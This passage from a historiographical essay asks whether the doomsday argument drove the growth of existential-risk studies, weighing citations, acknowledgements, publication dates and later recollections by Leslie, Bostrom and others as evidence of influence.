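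There is also little sign that the doomsday argument drove the field's growth. Beard and Torres think effective altruism's most important contribution was perhaps money, which supported existing institutes and helped found new ones at Cambridge and elsewhere. The movement's supporters wanted to protect an enormous future population, which the doomsday argument implies is improbable.

### Citations, acknowledgements and memories

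Citations can show what a writer took from a source only if someone checks what each one is for. A reader who just counted the references to Leslie's book in *Existential Risks* might conclude that the doomsday argument had shaped the whole paper.

Acknowledgements show that people were in contact before a work appeared. Bostrom's thanks to Leslie prove that Leslie commented on *Existential Risks*, but not that the comments changed anything. Dates can only rule influence out. Asimov's survey appeared ten years before Leslie's defence of the doomsday argument, so it owes nothing to that defence, but Leslie didn't necessarily get the idea of a survey from Asimov. The dates also need checking, because the timeline in Hear This Idea's article on Moynihan puts the doomsday argument in 1973, the year of the anthropic principle, whereas Leslie's article dates Carter's discovery to about 1984.

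Only the people involved can say what motivated them, and their recollections are most useful when written down soon afterwards. Leslie described his change of mind in print a month before his book was published, giving his estimates from before and after. There is little reason to doubt that the argument affected his estimate, but he does not say that it led him to take up the subject.

Bostrom and his friends spoke to Khatchadourian almost twenty years after the events, when Bostrom was already famous for warning about AI. They recalled his fascination with technology and his wish to live forever. But in 1996 he had written that solving the problem of the reference class should be a priority because beliefs about human survival depended on it. He discovered the Extropians and started writing about the doomsday argument in the same year, so we cannot tell from the dates or the interviews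 which of the two did more to turn him towards existential risk.
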